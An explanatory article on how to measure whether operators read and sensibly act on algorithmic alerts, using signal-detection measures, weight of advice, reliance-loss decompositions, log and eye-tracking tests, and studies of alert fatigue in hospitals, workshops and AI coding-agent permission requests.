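An analyst learns much more by also recording which alerts were real. Allison McCoy and colleagues proposed a framework of this kind for medication alerts. It distinguishes successes, justifiable overrides, failures to adhere, and unintended harm, according to *JAMIA: High alert overrides*, a summary in the trade publication HealthExec.

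A similar count for the informed operator gives 135 real alerts acted on and 15 ignored, and 265 false alerts acted on and 585 ignored. The inattentive and misinformed operators each acted on 60 real alerts and 340 false ones. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, turns these counts into a measure of sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of real alerts acted on) − z(share of false alerts acted on)

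The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 31 percent becomes −0.49. The informed operator acted on 90 percent of the real alerts and 31 percent of the false ones, so her sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.49, or about 1.77. The other two operators acted on 40 percent of both kinds, so their sensitivity is 0.

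Sensitivity therefore identifies the operator who overrides alerts skillfully, which the override rate could not do. It can't distinguish the inattentive operator from the misinformed one, because both have a sensitivity of 0.

Poor attention can also look like poor judgment in this analysis. Suppose the informed operator becomes so busy that she notices only half her alerts, at random, but judges those as well as before. She then acts on 45 percent of the real alerts and about 16 percent of the false ones, and her sensitivity falls from 1.77 to about 0.89. A manager might respond to that drop by sending her for training in diagnosis, although what she needs is fewer interruptions.

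The measure needs a fair number of real alerts. With 100 alerts, 15 of them real, an operator with no skill could easily score anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7. The analyst also has to know which ignored alerts were real and which alerts the operator acted on were false. That is easy in the invented workshop, but selective labels make it hard almost everywhere else.

### Compliance and reliance measured separately

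All these measures concern what operators do after an alert. In the workshop, none of the three operators inspects a machine without an alert. Measured as simple frequencies, each operator's compliance is therefore 40 percent and reliance 100 percent.

Signal-detection theory offers a more refined version. It represents a person's readiness to act by a threshold, c, which is lower for someone who acts more readily:

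c = −½ × [z(share of real events acted on) + z(share of non-events acted on)]

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measure how far alerts and silences shift this threshold:

compliance = c with no alert system − c after an alert

reliance = c after an all-clear − c with no alert system

A value of zero means that the system does not change the person's readiness to act. Calculating the value requires data from a period when people worked without alerts. A laboratory can arrange such a period, but a workplace may have to reconstruct the data from old records.

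Differences in skill can also affect this version of compliance. After an alert, c is 0.25 for the inattentive and misinformed operators and −0.40 for the informed one. If all three had the same threshold before the system arrived, the informed operator's compliance would be 0.65 higher, although she acts on the same number of alerts as the others. This is because the formula gives the 150 real alerts as much weight as the 850 false ones.

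Measuring compliance and reliance separately is most useful for checking whether operators have adjusted correctly to an algorithm's errors. Meyer argued that operators should decide whether to act on an alert based only on the positive predictive value, and whether to do nothing during a silence based only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences in which nothing is wrong (99.7 percent in the workshop). False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, while missed events should reduce reliance.

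*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while also watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in 40 of 80 test trials. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

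As predicted, students whose alert missed failures watched the gauge themselves. They caught 95 percent of the failures it missed, but tracked the ball less well than students with the perfect alert. The misses did not reduce their compliance. When their alert sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds).

The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert. They agreed with 93 percent of true alerts and 35 percent of false ones, so most of the time they were checking the gauge before deciding. But they also tracked the ball worse while the alert was silent than even the students with no alert. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent.

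Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. False alarms are much more noticeable than misses, so students may have decided the system was generally unreliable. The extra sounds may have distracted them. Or they may have kept an eye on the gauge so they could judge the next alert quickly, which would be preparation rather than distrust of the silence. The slow responses to alerts count somewhat against this last explanation. Dixon and colleagues also caution that their result does not rule out a single underlying level of trust that affects both behaviours.

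In that experiment, either the alerts or the silences were perfectly reliable, which is rare in practice. Wiczorek and colleagues made both imperfect in a task that resembled airport baggage screening. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, where a red cue signaled a threat and a green cue signaled none. When the red cue was 90 percent accurate, students complied with it about equally whether the green cue was 75 or 95 percent accurate. When the green cue was 90 percent accurate, they relied on it if the red cue was 95 percent accurate, but not at all if the red cue was only 75 percent accurate.

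How noticeable the errors were is a less convincing explanation here, since both cues were visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, and so stop relying on an all-clear as soon as anything lowers their trust in the system. In some other experiments, though, misses have slightly reduced compliance too.

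Inspections of machines that have set off no alert are worth recording. If a run of false alarms leads technicians to start making these inspections, they may misunderstand what the absence of an alert means. Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst should check that faults haven't become more common among machines without alerts.

### How far people move towards advice

Some algorithms give a number, such as a 15 percent risk, and researchers can then measure how much it changes the operator's own estimate. They ask for an estimate before and after she sees the advice and calculate the weight of advice:

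weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 5 percent, receives advice of 15 percent and ends at 10 percent has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The formula doesn't work if the advice equals her first estimate.

The workshop's alerts contain no number, but suppose each one gave the average risk, 15 percent, and that each operator starts from the base rate of 1 percent and looks up the machine's details only after noticing an alert. The inattentive operator raises her estimate to 15 percent for the 400 alerts she notices and leaves it at 1 percent for the rest, so her average weight is 0.4.

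The informed operator's final estimate is 33.75 percent for some machines and 2.5 percent for others. Her weights of advice are 2.3 and 0.1 respectively, and they average 1.0 across all the machines. The misinformed operator thinks that every real alert comes with a high gauge reading, so her final estimate is either 37.5 percent or zero, and her average weight is also 1.0. The average weight of advice therefore distinguishes the inattentive operator from the misinformed one, which sensitivity could not do, but it does not distinguish the misinformed operator from the informed one.

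Even this depends on how the analyst treats values below 0 or above 1. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, because they assume that a sensible final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. That assumption is wrong for an operator whose own information confirms the alert, since her final estimate should go beyond the advice. After this replacement, the averages are 0.40 for the inattentive operator, 0.46 for the informed one and 0.40 for the misinformed one, and most of the difference disappears.

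The weight of advice is also hard to measure in practice when an operator is inattentive, because asking for her estimate after an alert would draw her attention to the alert she was about to miss. The measure is therefore better suited to studying what people do with advice they have read.

### Asking people whether they trust the system

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is probably the best-known trust questionnaire. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements express confidence in the system and others suspicion of it. To get a single score, the analyst subtracts each suspicion rating from 8, then averages all 12 ratings.

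The workshop example does not determine how the three operators would score on trust. The inattentive operator acts on every alert she notices, so she may well report high trust. The misinformed operator may also do so, because she thinks the alerts are excellent when her gauge is high. The informed operator knows that 85 percent of the alerts are false and might give the lowest score of the three, even though she makes the best use of the system.

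High trust is not always desirable either. Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust should match what a system can do, which they called calibration. They used the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The misinformed operator has a problem with resolution, because her trust in an alert varies with a gauge that is unrelated to it. A questionnaire about the system as a whole would not detect this.

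Calibration of trust is hard to assess from a rating scale. A trust score of 5.2 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular predictive value, so an analyst can't tell whether it is too high for an algorithm whose alerts are right 15 percent of the time. The analyst can instead ask operators how many alerts in 100 they expect to be real and compare their answers with the records.

Stated trust also seems to be a weak guide to what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, cites recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative, or trust one because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people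 underused the AI mainly because they overrated their own information, which questions about trust in the AI would not have revealed.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. Trust scores might predict more about technicians who have worked with an alert system for years, because they have had more opportunity to align their attitudes and behaviour. But even an accurate prediction of how often they respond wouldn't show whether their overrides were justified.

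### Scores for appropriate reliance

Researchers who are dissatisfied with trust scores often measure "appropriate reliance" instead, which usually means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. "Reliance" here means following advice, rather than taking no action when there is no alert. The table applies these definitions to the workshop's 1,000 alerts, counting an alert as correct if the machine had a fault.

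| Operator | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Decisions that proved correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 60% | 40% | 57% | $610,000 |
| Informed | 10% | 31% | 72% | $235,000 |
| Misinformed | 60% | 40% | 57% | $610,000 |
| Acts on every alert | 0% | 100% | 15% | $400,000 |
| Acts on no alert | 100% | 0% | 85% | $750,000 |

Ignoring every alert gives the highest share of decisions that proved correct, but it is also the most expensive policy. A needless $400 inspection lowers this score as much as a $5,000 failure does. The score also depends on hindsight, so the informed operator's 265 needless inspections count as over-reliance, even though each of those machines had a 33.75 percent risk of failure and was well worth inspecting.

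Twenty of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people switched when they had been wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their decision when they had been right and the advice was wrong. This is an improvement when people's first decisions vary. But without an alert, the operators in the workshop would leave every machine alone, so the two scores would only repeat the information already in the table: 90 and 69 percent for the informed operator, and 40 and 60 percent for the others.

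Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which a change such as adding explanations improved appropriate reliance, five in which such a change made it worse and six with no explicit effect. The results may differ partly because the studies measured reliance in different ways.

### Splitting the loss in two

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

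Guo and colleagues start from cases where the person's own recommendation differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which she follows the AI. They then calculate three expected payoffs. The benchmark is what a rational person with all the available information would earn. The restricted benchmark is what she would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to do so. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The losses are:

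reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual payoff) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are measured in payoffs, so a mistake adds little to either loss when the options have nearly equal expected payoffs. The remedies also differ. Someone with wrong beliefs about the AI's accuracy may need to see its track record, while someone who uses the information in each case poorly may need better incentives or a better display.

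In the workshop, the reliance level is 40 percent for all three operators. The split for the inattentive operator depends on what information the analyst thinks the operator could have used. The numbers for the misinformed operator are identical.

| Information the analyst assumes she had | Benchmark cost | Restricted benchmark cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the informed operator knew | $235,000 | $235,000 | $0 | $375,000 |
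| Only the alert | $400,000 | $610,000 | $210,000 | $0 |

(The losses are in dollars because, if she had only the alert, the benchmark equals the baseline and the formulas would divide by zero.)

If she could have known what the informed operator knew, she acted on the right share of alerts, 40 percent, but picked the wrong ones. If she had only the alert, she should have acted on all of them, and her entire loss comes from relying on the algorithm too little. An analyst who is unsure what operators can see should do the calculation under both assumptions.

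The method reveals more about the informed operator. Suppose the analyst doesn't know about her private information and sets the benchmark cost at $400,000, while her actual cost is $235,000. Nobody can beat a correctly calculated benchmark on average, so if she consistently beats this one, she must know something the analyst has left out.

The framework is less suited to detecting inattention. Guo and colleagues assume that people consult the AI's recommendation before they decide, which is reasonable for the experiments they had in mind but not for a workshop where alerts go unread. An analyst using the method would attribute the inattentive operator's loss to poor discrimination or insufficient reliance, and correcting either would not help her notice alerts.

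### What response times add

An operator who dismisses an alert in half a second has probably not weighed it up, even if she turns out to be right. Evidence-accumulation models use response times as well as choices to work out how people reach decisions. In the standard version, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, for example "act" or "dismiss". The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct choice. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. For someone who starts halfway between the boundaries, with the noise set to a standard level:

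probability of a correct choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

Suppose one person has a drift rate of 1 and boundaries 2 apart, while another has a drift rate of 2 and boundaries 1 apart. Both choose correctly 88 percent of the time, but the first takes an average of 0.76 seconds to decide and the second 0.19 seconds. Accuracy alone would not distinguish them, although the first has weaker evidence and is more cautious. Fuller versions of the model let the starting point vary, to capture a bias towards one choice before any evidence arrives, and add the time taken to see the alert and press a key.

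In principle, such a model could tell the workshop's three operators apart. The informed operator's evidence would build towards acting on real alerts and towards dismissing false ones. The misinformed operator would take a normal time to decide, but her evidence would build in the same way for real and false alerts. Adding the gauge reading to the model would explain her choices. The inattentive operator would have no response times for the alerts she never noticed, or times too short for reading if the software made her click them away.

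The term "evidence accumulation" also has a simpler meaning. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, use it for how much information people collected about ships' movements before making a decision. In training, people had to collect a lot of information and use a machine-learning aid heavily. When they were then allowed to choose, they collected less information and used the aid less, but still did better than in trials without the aid. Counting what operators look up before they decide is easier than fitting a model to their response times, and often more practical outside the laboratory.

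The models work best with many quick decisions of the same kind, each with a precise start and finish. Clicks on prescribing alerts may come close to this, although a physician who recognizes an alert from its title can dismiss it quickly for good reasons. Truck repairs do not fit, because a technician may read an alert at nine, finish another job, wait for a free bay and start the repair after lunch. A model that treated those hours as decision time would greatly overestimate her caution.

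## Testing whether operators noticed the alert

An analyst can't distinguish the workshop's inattentive operator, who never saw 600 of her alerts, from the misinformed one, who read every alert, by counting inspections and faults. The analyst can instead try to observe whether each operator reads the alerts. The methods range from querying the software's logs, which takes almost no effort, to running a session with an eye-tracker. With any of them, the analyst can mistake something else for attention.

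### Opening and acknowledging

Alert software often records when an operator opens or acknowledges an alert. If the workshop's software did so reliably, its log would list 1,000 opened alerts for the misinformed operator and 400 for the inattentive one, and the manager would need no further test.

Real logs are harder to interpret. An operator may acknowledge an alarm only to stop the noise, or clear forty at once at the end of a shift. She may also read an alert's title in a list without opening it, or hear about the alert from a colleague.

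A written reason is better evidence than a click that someone read the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of a blood-pressure alert, the alert fired 1,243 times and users typed 98 comments, some explaining that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. A clinician who writes that has almost certainly read the recommendation. But most users type nothing, and someone in a hurry can pick any reason from a list without reading the alert.

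The number of alarms an operator acknowledges is a poor measure of attention unless the analyst knows which alarms mattered. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, many of them chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They used logs because eye-trackers and brain-wave caps are too intrusive for daily work. In a scenario with a flood of alarms, participants whose system filtered out non-critical alarms acknowledged and silenced more alarms than participants without the filter, and fewer of them let the reactor overheat. Amazu and colleagues interpret the extra acknowledgements as better alarm management, but elsewhere in the paper they treat acknowledging many alarms as a sign that the operator has failed to pick out the critical one. Another group had the filter and also read its procedures on screen instead of on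 paper. This group acknowledged fewer alarms in the flood than the group with paper procedures, but the consequences for the plant did not differ significantly.

### Time spent on the alert

Logs may also show how long an alert stayed on the screen. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed one alert at a Singapore hospital campus from the day it went live. The alert prompted physicians to consider removing a urinary catheter when they opened the record of a patient who had had one for an extended period. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91 percent of the time. They dismissed 72.5 percent of all alerts within three seconds, and 13 percent within one.

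The alert contained an 18-word statement about infections, which takes four or five seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Physicians spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. Many probably read the statement at first and later stopped.

But a physician who knows the alert only has to recognize it and remember whether this patient still needs the catheter. The alert also returned each time she opened the record until she ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. On average, a physician saw it about eight times for the same patient. By the eighth time, she could dismiss it in one second because she had already thought about it when it first appeared. An analyst who uses dismissal speed as evidence should therefore start with the first alert for each patient.

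Bad timing can also make a dismissal quick. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described alerts about resuscitation status that appeared on opening a chart for another reason, when "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority." This clinician had noticed the alert and put it off. A long delay before dismissal is no more conclusive, since the phone may have rung while the alert was open.

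A cutoff is easier to defend if the analyst tests it. She can show the alert to a few colleagues for one, two or three seconds, ask them what it recommended, and find the shortest viewing time after which they can answer correctly.

### Planted alerts

An analyst can also insert an alert whose correct response she already knows. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

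In the workshop, the correct response to a planted alert has to depend only on reading it, such as entering a code given in its last line. If the alert looked like any other, the misinformed operator would ignore it whenever her gauge was low, and the analyst would wrongly record her as inattentive. With 20 coded alerts, the misinformed operator would enter all 20 codes and the inattentive one about eight. Chance could easily put the inattentive operator's score anywhere between 4 and 12, but is very unlikely to raise it to 20.

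Operators may learn to recognize planted alerts, or warn each other and read more carefully until the test is over. Planting too many can also give operators a better reason to ignore the other alerts. Adding 20 to the workshop's 1,000 would barely lower the positive predictive value, but adding 200 would lower it from 15 to 12.5 percent.

In a hospital, a planted alert could delay a patient's treatment, so a simulator is safer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which clinicians handled drug alerts in a simulated system under time pressure. They made some of their errors automatically, without conscious attention.

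### Permission requests from AI coding agents

Planted tests are most useful when nearly all the routine cases have the same right answer. AI coding agents are a current example. These programs write and run software, and may ask the user's permission before deleting a file or running a command. Even if a user approves almost every request, the approval rate alone can't show that they have stopped reading the requests.

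Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who reads them all without error approves 990, or 99 percent. A user who reads a random half and approves the rest lets about five dangerous requests through and approves about 99.5 percent. A user who reads none approves 100 percent. The approval rates are almost identical, although the users' exposure to harm is very different. If the developer planted 20 dangerous requests in a closed test environment, the first user would refuse all 20, the second about 10 and the third none.

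The approval rate also depends on what the agent asks about. If the careful user gives standing permission for 900 harmless commands, only 100 requests remain, and she approves 90 percent of them. Her approval rate falls by nine points, even though she reads no more carefully than before.

Approving requests unread can be sensible. If the agent works on a copy of the files and a dangerous command would cost $50 to undo, a 1 percent risk means an expected loss of 50 cents per request. Reading a request for a minute costs $1 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. The same habit would be reckless if the agent could delete the only copy of a customer database.

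### Recall questions and eye-tracking

Asking operators what they remember is slower than searching logs, but it can reveal whether they understood an alert. At the end of a shift, an analyst might ask which machines had alerts and what each alert recommended. Some questions should be about alerts that never occurred. An operator who says she remembers half of these is guessing, and the analyst should lower her score on the real alerts accordingly.

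Forgetting is easily mistaken for inattention. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week lowered the odds that recipients could recall a message's content by 41 percent. If half of them would otherwise have remembered it, only 37 percent would after one more message per week. They may have read the messages less carefully, or read them and confused one with another. Asking operators within a minute or two of the alert reduces this problem but interrupts their work.

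Asking people whether they feel fatigued is a weaker test of whether they noticed an alert. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) found that nurses who reported more alert fatigue also reported a stronger intention to override alerts, but the survey did not measure how they responded to any actual alert.

An eye-tracker records where the operator looked and for how long. It could show that the inattentive operator never looked at 600 of the alerts, and it avoids the problem of operators acknowledging alerts only to silence a noise. It usually needs a controlled setting, and people who know their eyes are being tracked may be more careful than usual.

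People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The gorilla had nothing to do with their task, so the rate is weak evidence of how often clinicians overlook alerts. But an analyst who counted every glance as attention would have wrongly concluded that those 12 radiologists noticed it. Combining eye-tracking with a recall question would reveal this error.

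### Overload or desensitization

Once an analyst has established that operators miss alerts, the next step is to find out why. "Alert fatigue" covers at least two explanations. Under cognitive overload, operators receive more information than they have time or mental capacity to sort. Under desensitization, repeated exposure to the same alert dulls their response. Designers should address overload by cutting uninformative alerts, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance.

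Ancker and colleagues compared the explanations using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The number of patients clinicians saw and the number of visits they had showed no detectable effect on how often they accepted reminders. Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, which would take a clinician from 20 percent to 14. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.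 Clinicians whose patients had more medical conditions also accepted fewer reminders, but this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance once the analysis included the other factors.

To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch. If exposure weakens the response, acceptance should start high and then fall. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

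These findings fit overload better than desensitization, but they don't establish that clinicians failed to read anything. A repeated reminder is often one the clinician has already considered, and overriding it again may be correct. The researchers could not check which overrides were appropriate because there were more than a million alerts. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which contradicts a simple overload explanation, though an unmeasured difference in their patients may be the reason. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts over four times as often as physicians did, which suggests a difference in knowledge rather than attention. They may have had less training in pharmacology and so more use for the advice.

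Other hospitals have seen responses decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) found that overrides at one tertiary hospital changed significantly over 18 months, with larger increases among doctors who received more alerts. The New York clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitized when the six new ones appeared. In that case, acceptance would have started low and had little room to fall. Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitization elsewhere.

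### Habit or judgment

Wang and colleagues used the catheter alert to try to measure the kind of habit that Baysari and colleagues blame for many overrides. They gave each physician a habit strength, H, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if she dismissed the alert and 0 if she acted on it, and α is how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65. Acting on the next alert lowers it to 0.59.

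Physicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when their habit strength was high, even compared with their own behaviour at other times. An increase of one standard deviation in habit strength raised the odds of dismissal by 64 to 81 percent, depending on α. Physicians already dismissed 91 percent of alerts, so this corresponds to a rise to about 94 or 95 percent. The pattern held for physicians of every rank.

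H is a weighted average of past dismissals, so it does not show why a physician dismissed the alert. A physician who has correctly learned that the alert rarely applies to her patients will also have dismissed it often and will keep doing so. Wang and colleagues do not claim that habit caused the dismissals. To separate habit from considered judgment, an analyst needs data from situations in which the two lead to different behaviour.

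| Situation | If overriding is a habit | If the operator judges the alert irrelevant after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert looks different but has the same content | Overrides fall for a while | Overrides stay about the same |
| The alert looks the same but has unusually serious content | Overrides continue | Overrides fall |
| A familiar alert appears for a new patient | Dismissal is as quick as for a repeat | Dismissal takes longer than for a repeat |

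The second row needs some care, because an operator who sensibly stopped reading a worthless type of alert would also miss the serious one.

Existing records sometimes allow a rough version of these comparisons. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), physicians in an emergency department overrode 57 percent of alerts for the sickest patients and 69 percent for the least sick. A purely automatic response to the look of an alert would not vary with how sick the patient was. Still, the physicians may have been reacting to the patient rather than to anything in the alert, and they overrode most alerts even for the sickest patients.

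Research on computer security warnings offers more direct evidence that appearance matters. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) showed people warnings over a five-day workweek while recording their eye movements and brain activity. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings about what phone apps could access less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

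Changing the color of a warning's border doesn't make its content more relevant, so if clinicians respond differently after the change, judgment alone can't explain the difference. Changing the look may still be a poor remedy for a hospital whose alerts are mostly useless, since clinicians would spend more time reading alerts they should ignore.

### Better advice, less effort

Besides fatigue, operators may pay less attention because the algorithm is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with enough mathematical ability. He built the applications from survey data that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter received either no advice or advice from an algorithm that was right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, and he told them how accurate their algorithm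 was. The web page hid the details of each application behind buttons, so he didn't need an eye-tracker to count what recruiters chose to read.

Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent less time on each application and clicked on fewer details than those with the 75 percent algorithm. They also followed the advice more often and made less accurate assessments. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear only on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence, not when Dell'Acqua counted correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without advice. More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the advantage of the 75 percent algorithm. The analysis excluded 19 recruiters who had failed a simple attention check.

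His model explains how this can happen when people choose their effort rationally. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking the evidence guarantees a correct decision but reduces the payoff by C. Suppose C is 0.1. If good advice makes a recruiter 92 percent sure, checking would raise her chance of being right by only 0.08, which is less than C, so she follows the advice and is wrong 8 percent of the time. If weaker advice leaves her 80 percent sure, she checks and is always right. The better advice makes her less accurate but raises her expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.92.

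In the model of Boyacı and colleagues, by contrast, a tool never lowers overall accuracy. The main reason for the difference is that their decision-maker stops examining the evidence once she is sure enough, whereas Dell'Acqua's becomes certain whenever she checks. Which model fits a workplace better depends on how much a careful inspection reveals there.

The recruiters' lower effort may not have been a mistake. They earned $40 an hour on average, or 67 cents a minute, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the last 32 applications, each correct decision earned about 60 cents. Spending an extra minute to make a correct decision 10 percentage points more likely would have added about six cents to a recruiter's expected bonus. An employer who loses thousands of dollars from a bad hire would want recruiters to spend that minute, but would have to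 pay them for it.

### When the algorithm is silent

When an operator is inattentive while the system is silent, an analyst has no unread alert to find, only missed events such as the 50 workshop faults that triggered no alert. Researchers often call such misses complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

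In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) accept that complacency exists but, like Moray and Inagaki, warn against inferring it from missed events. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software helped some readers with some cases but made other decisions worse, even though some readers said they didn't trust it.

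This could happen in several ways. A reader may search unmarked areas less because she has correctly learned that they seldom contain cancer. She may spend so long dismissing false marks that she has no time to finish the search. Or she may search everything but become stricter about borderline findings in unmarked areas. Screening programs can recall only so many women for further tests, so she may do this to offset extra recalls prompted by the marks. In that last case, an eye-tracker would show a thorough search, and a reminder to pay attention would not help.

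An analyst can separate these mechanisms by recording what operators look at and what they decide, with and without the system. A thorough search followed by a different decision suggests a changed standard, while an incomplete search suggests reduced attention, perhaps because operators spent time on false marks. Alberdi and colleagues note that making readers record a decision before they see the marks, though an obvious safeguard, could backfire if the extra step adds to the time pressure.

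They also review a set of flight-simulation experiments that give stronger evidence of complacency. Participants knew that the automated aid sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments were always right. Many still missed events that the aid did not flag, and participants with an imperfect aid made more errors than those with no aid. Even there, whether participants were complacent depends on what else they had to do.

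### Was the inattention a mistake?

When the tests confirm that an operator left alerts unread, we still need to know whether she misjudged how much attention to pay. Comparing the value of reading an alert with the time it takes gives a first answer, but the effort of staying alert all day is hard to measure. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, by Bronchetti and colleagues, studies what people will give up for a reminder or some other aid to attention, which avoids having to measure that effort directly.

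Simply comparing an aid's price with the extra money it earns isn't enough, because people may dislike being reminded. The test looks instead at how the aid's value changes when the reward for completing a task rises. Suppose a reminder raises someone's chance of earning a bonus from 50 to 79 percent. If the bonus increases by $1, she can expect about 79 cents more with the reminder and 50 cents more without it. The reminder should therefore be worth 29 cents more to her. In general:

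rise in the aid's value per extra $1 of reward = chance of success with the aid − chance without it

The nuisance of the reminder is the same at both bonus levels, so it cancels out. She may also try harder when the bonus rises, but if she was already choosing the best level of effort, a small change in effort barely affects her net payoff.

The first experiment offered an eight-week online programming course to students and recent graduates. Some could earn money for completing lessons, and others for using a tool that put the lessons in their calendars. Under the theory, a $1 reward for completing lessons should increase planning by as much as a $1 reward for planning increases lesson completion. In the first week, the reward for completing lessons increased planning by 2.5 percentage points, while the reward for planning increased lesson completion by 3.9 points. The difference suggests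 that participants undervalued planning, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm it.

The second experiment had 2,306 participants, who could earn a bonus by completing an online survey two days to six weeks later. Before learning their bonus and delay, they stated how much they would pay for three reminder emails under each combination of the two. In the third experiment, 1,465 participants judged whether an image contained more correct or incorrect sums, and could pay for a version with fewer sums or one with a more obvious answer.

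| Aid | Effect on chance of success | Predicted rise in value per extra $1 | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | +29 points | 29 cents | 7 cents |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | +16 points | 16 cents | 2 cents |
| Fewer sums, first round | +19 points | 19 cents | 10 cents |
| More obvious answer, first round | +26 points | 26 cents | −1 cent |

People were willing to pay more for reminders when more money was at stake, but far less than they should have been. Experience did not correct this. In the second round of the third experiment, higher stakes raised the amount people would pay by only 3 cents for both aids, even though some participants had received feedback on how they did with and without the aid.

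Bronchetti and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated the effect of reminders, by about 84 percent. This counts against one possible defense, that participants knew how useful reminders are in general but not how useful they would be for a survey in, say, three weeks. In that case, they would have overvalued the least effective reminders and undervalued the most effective.

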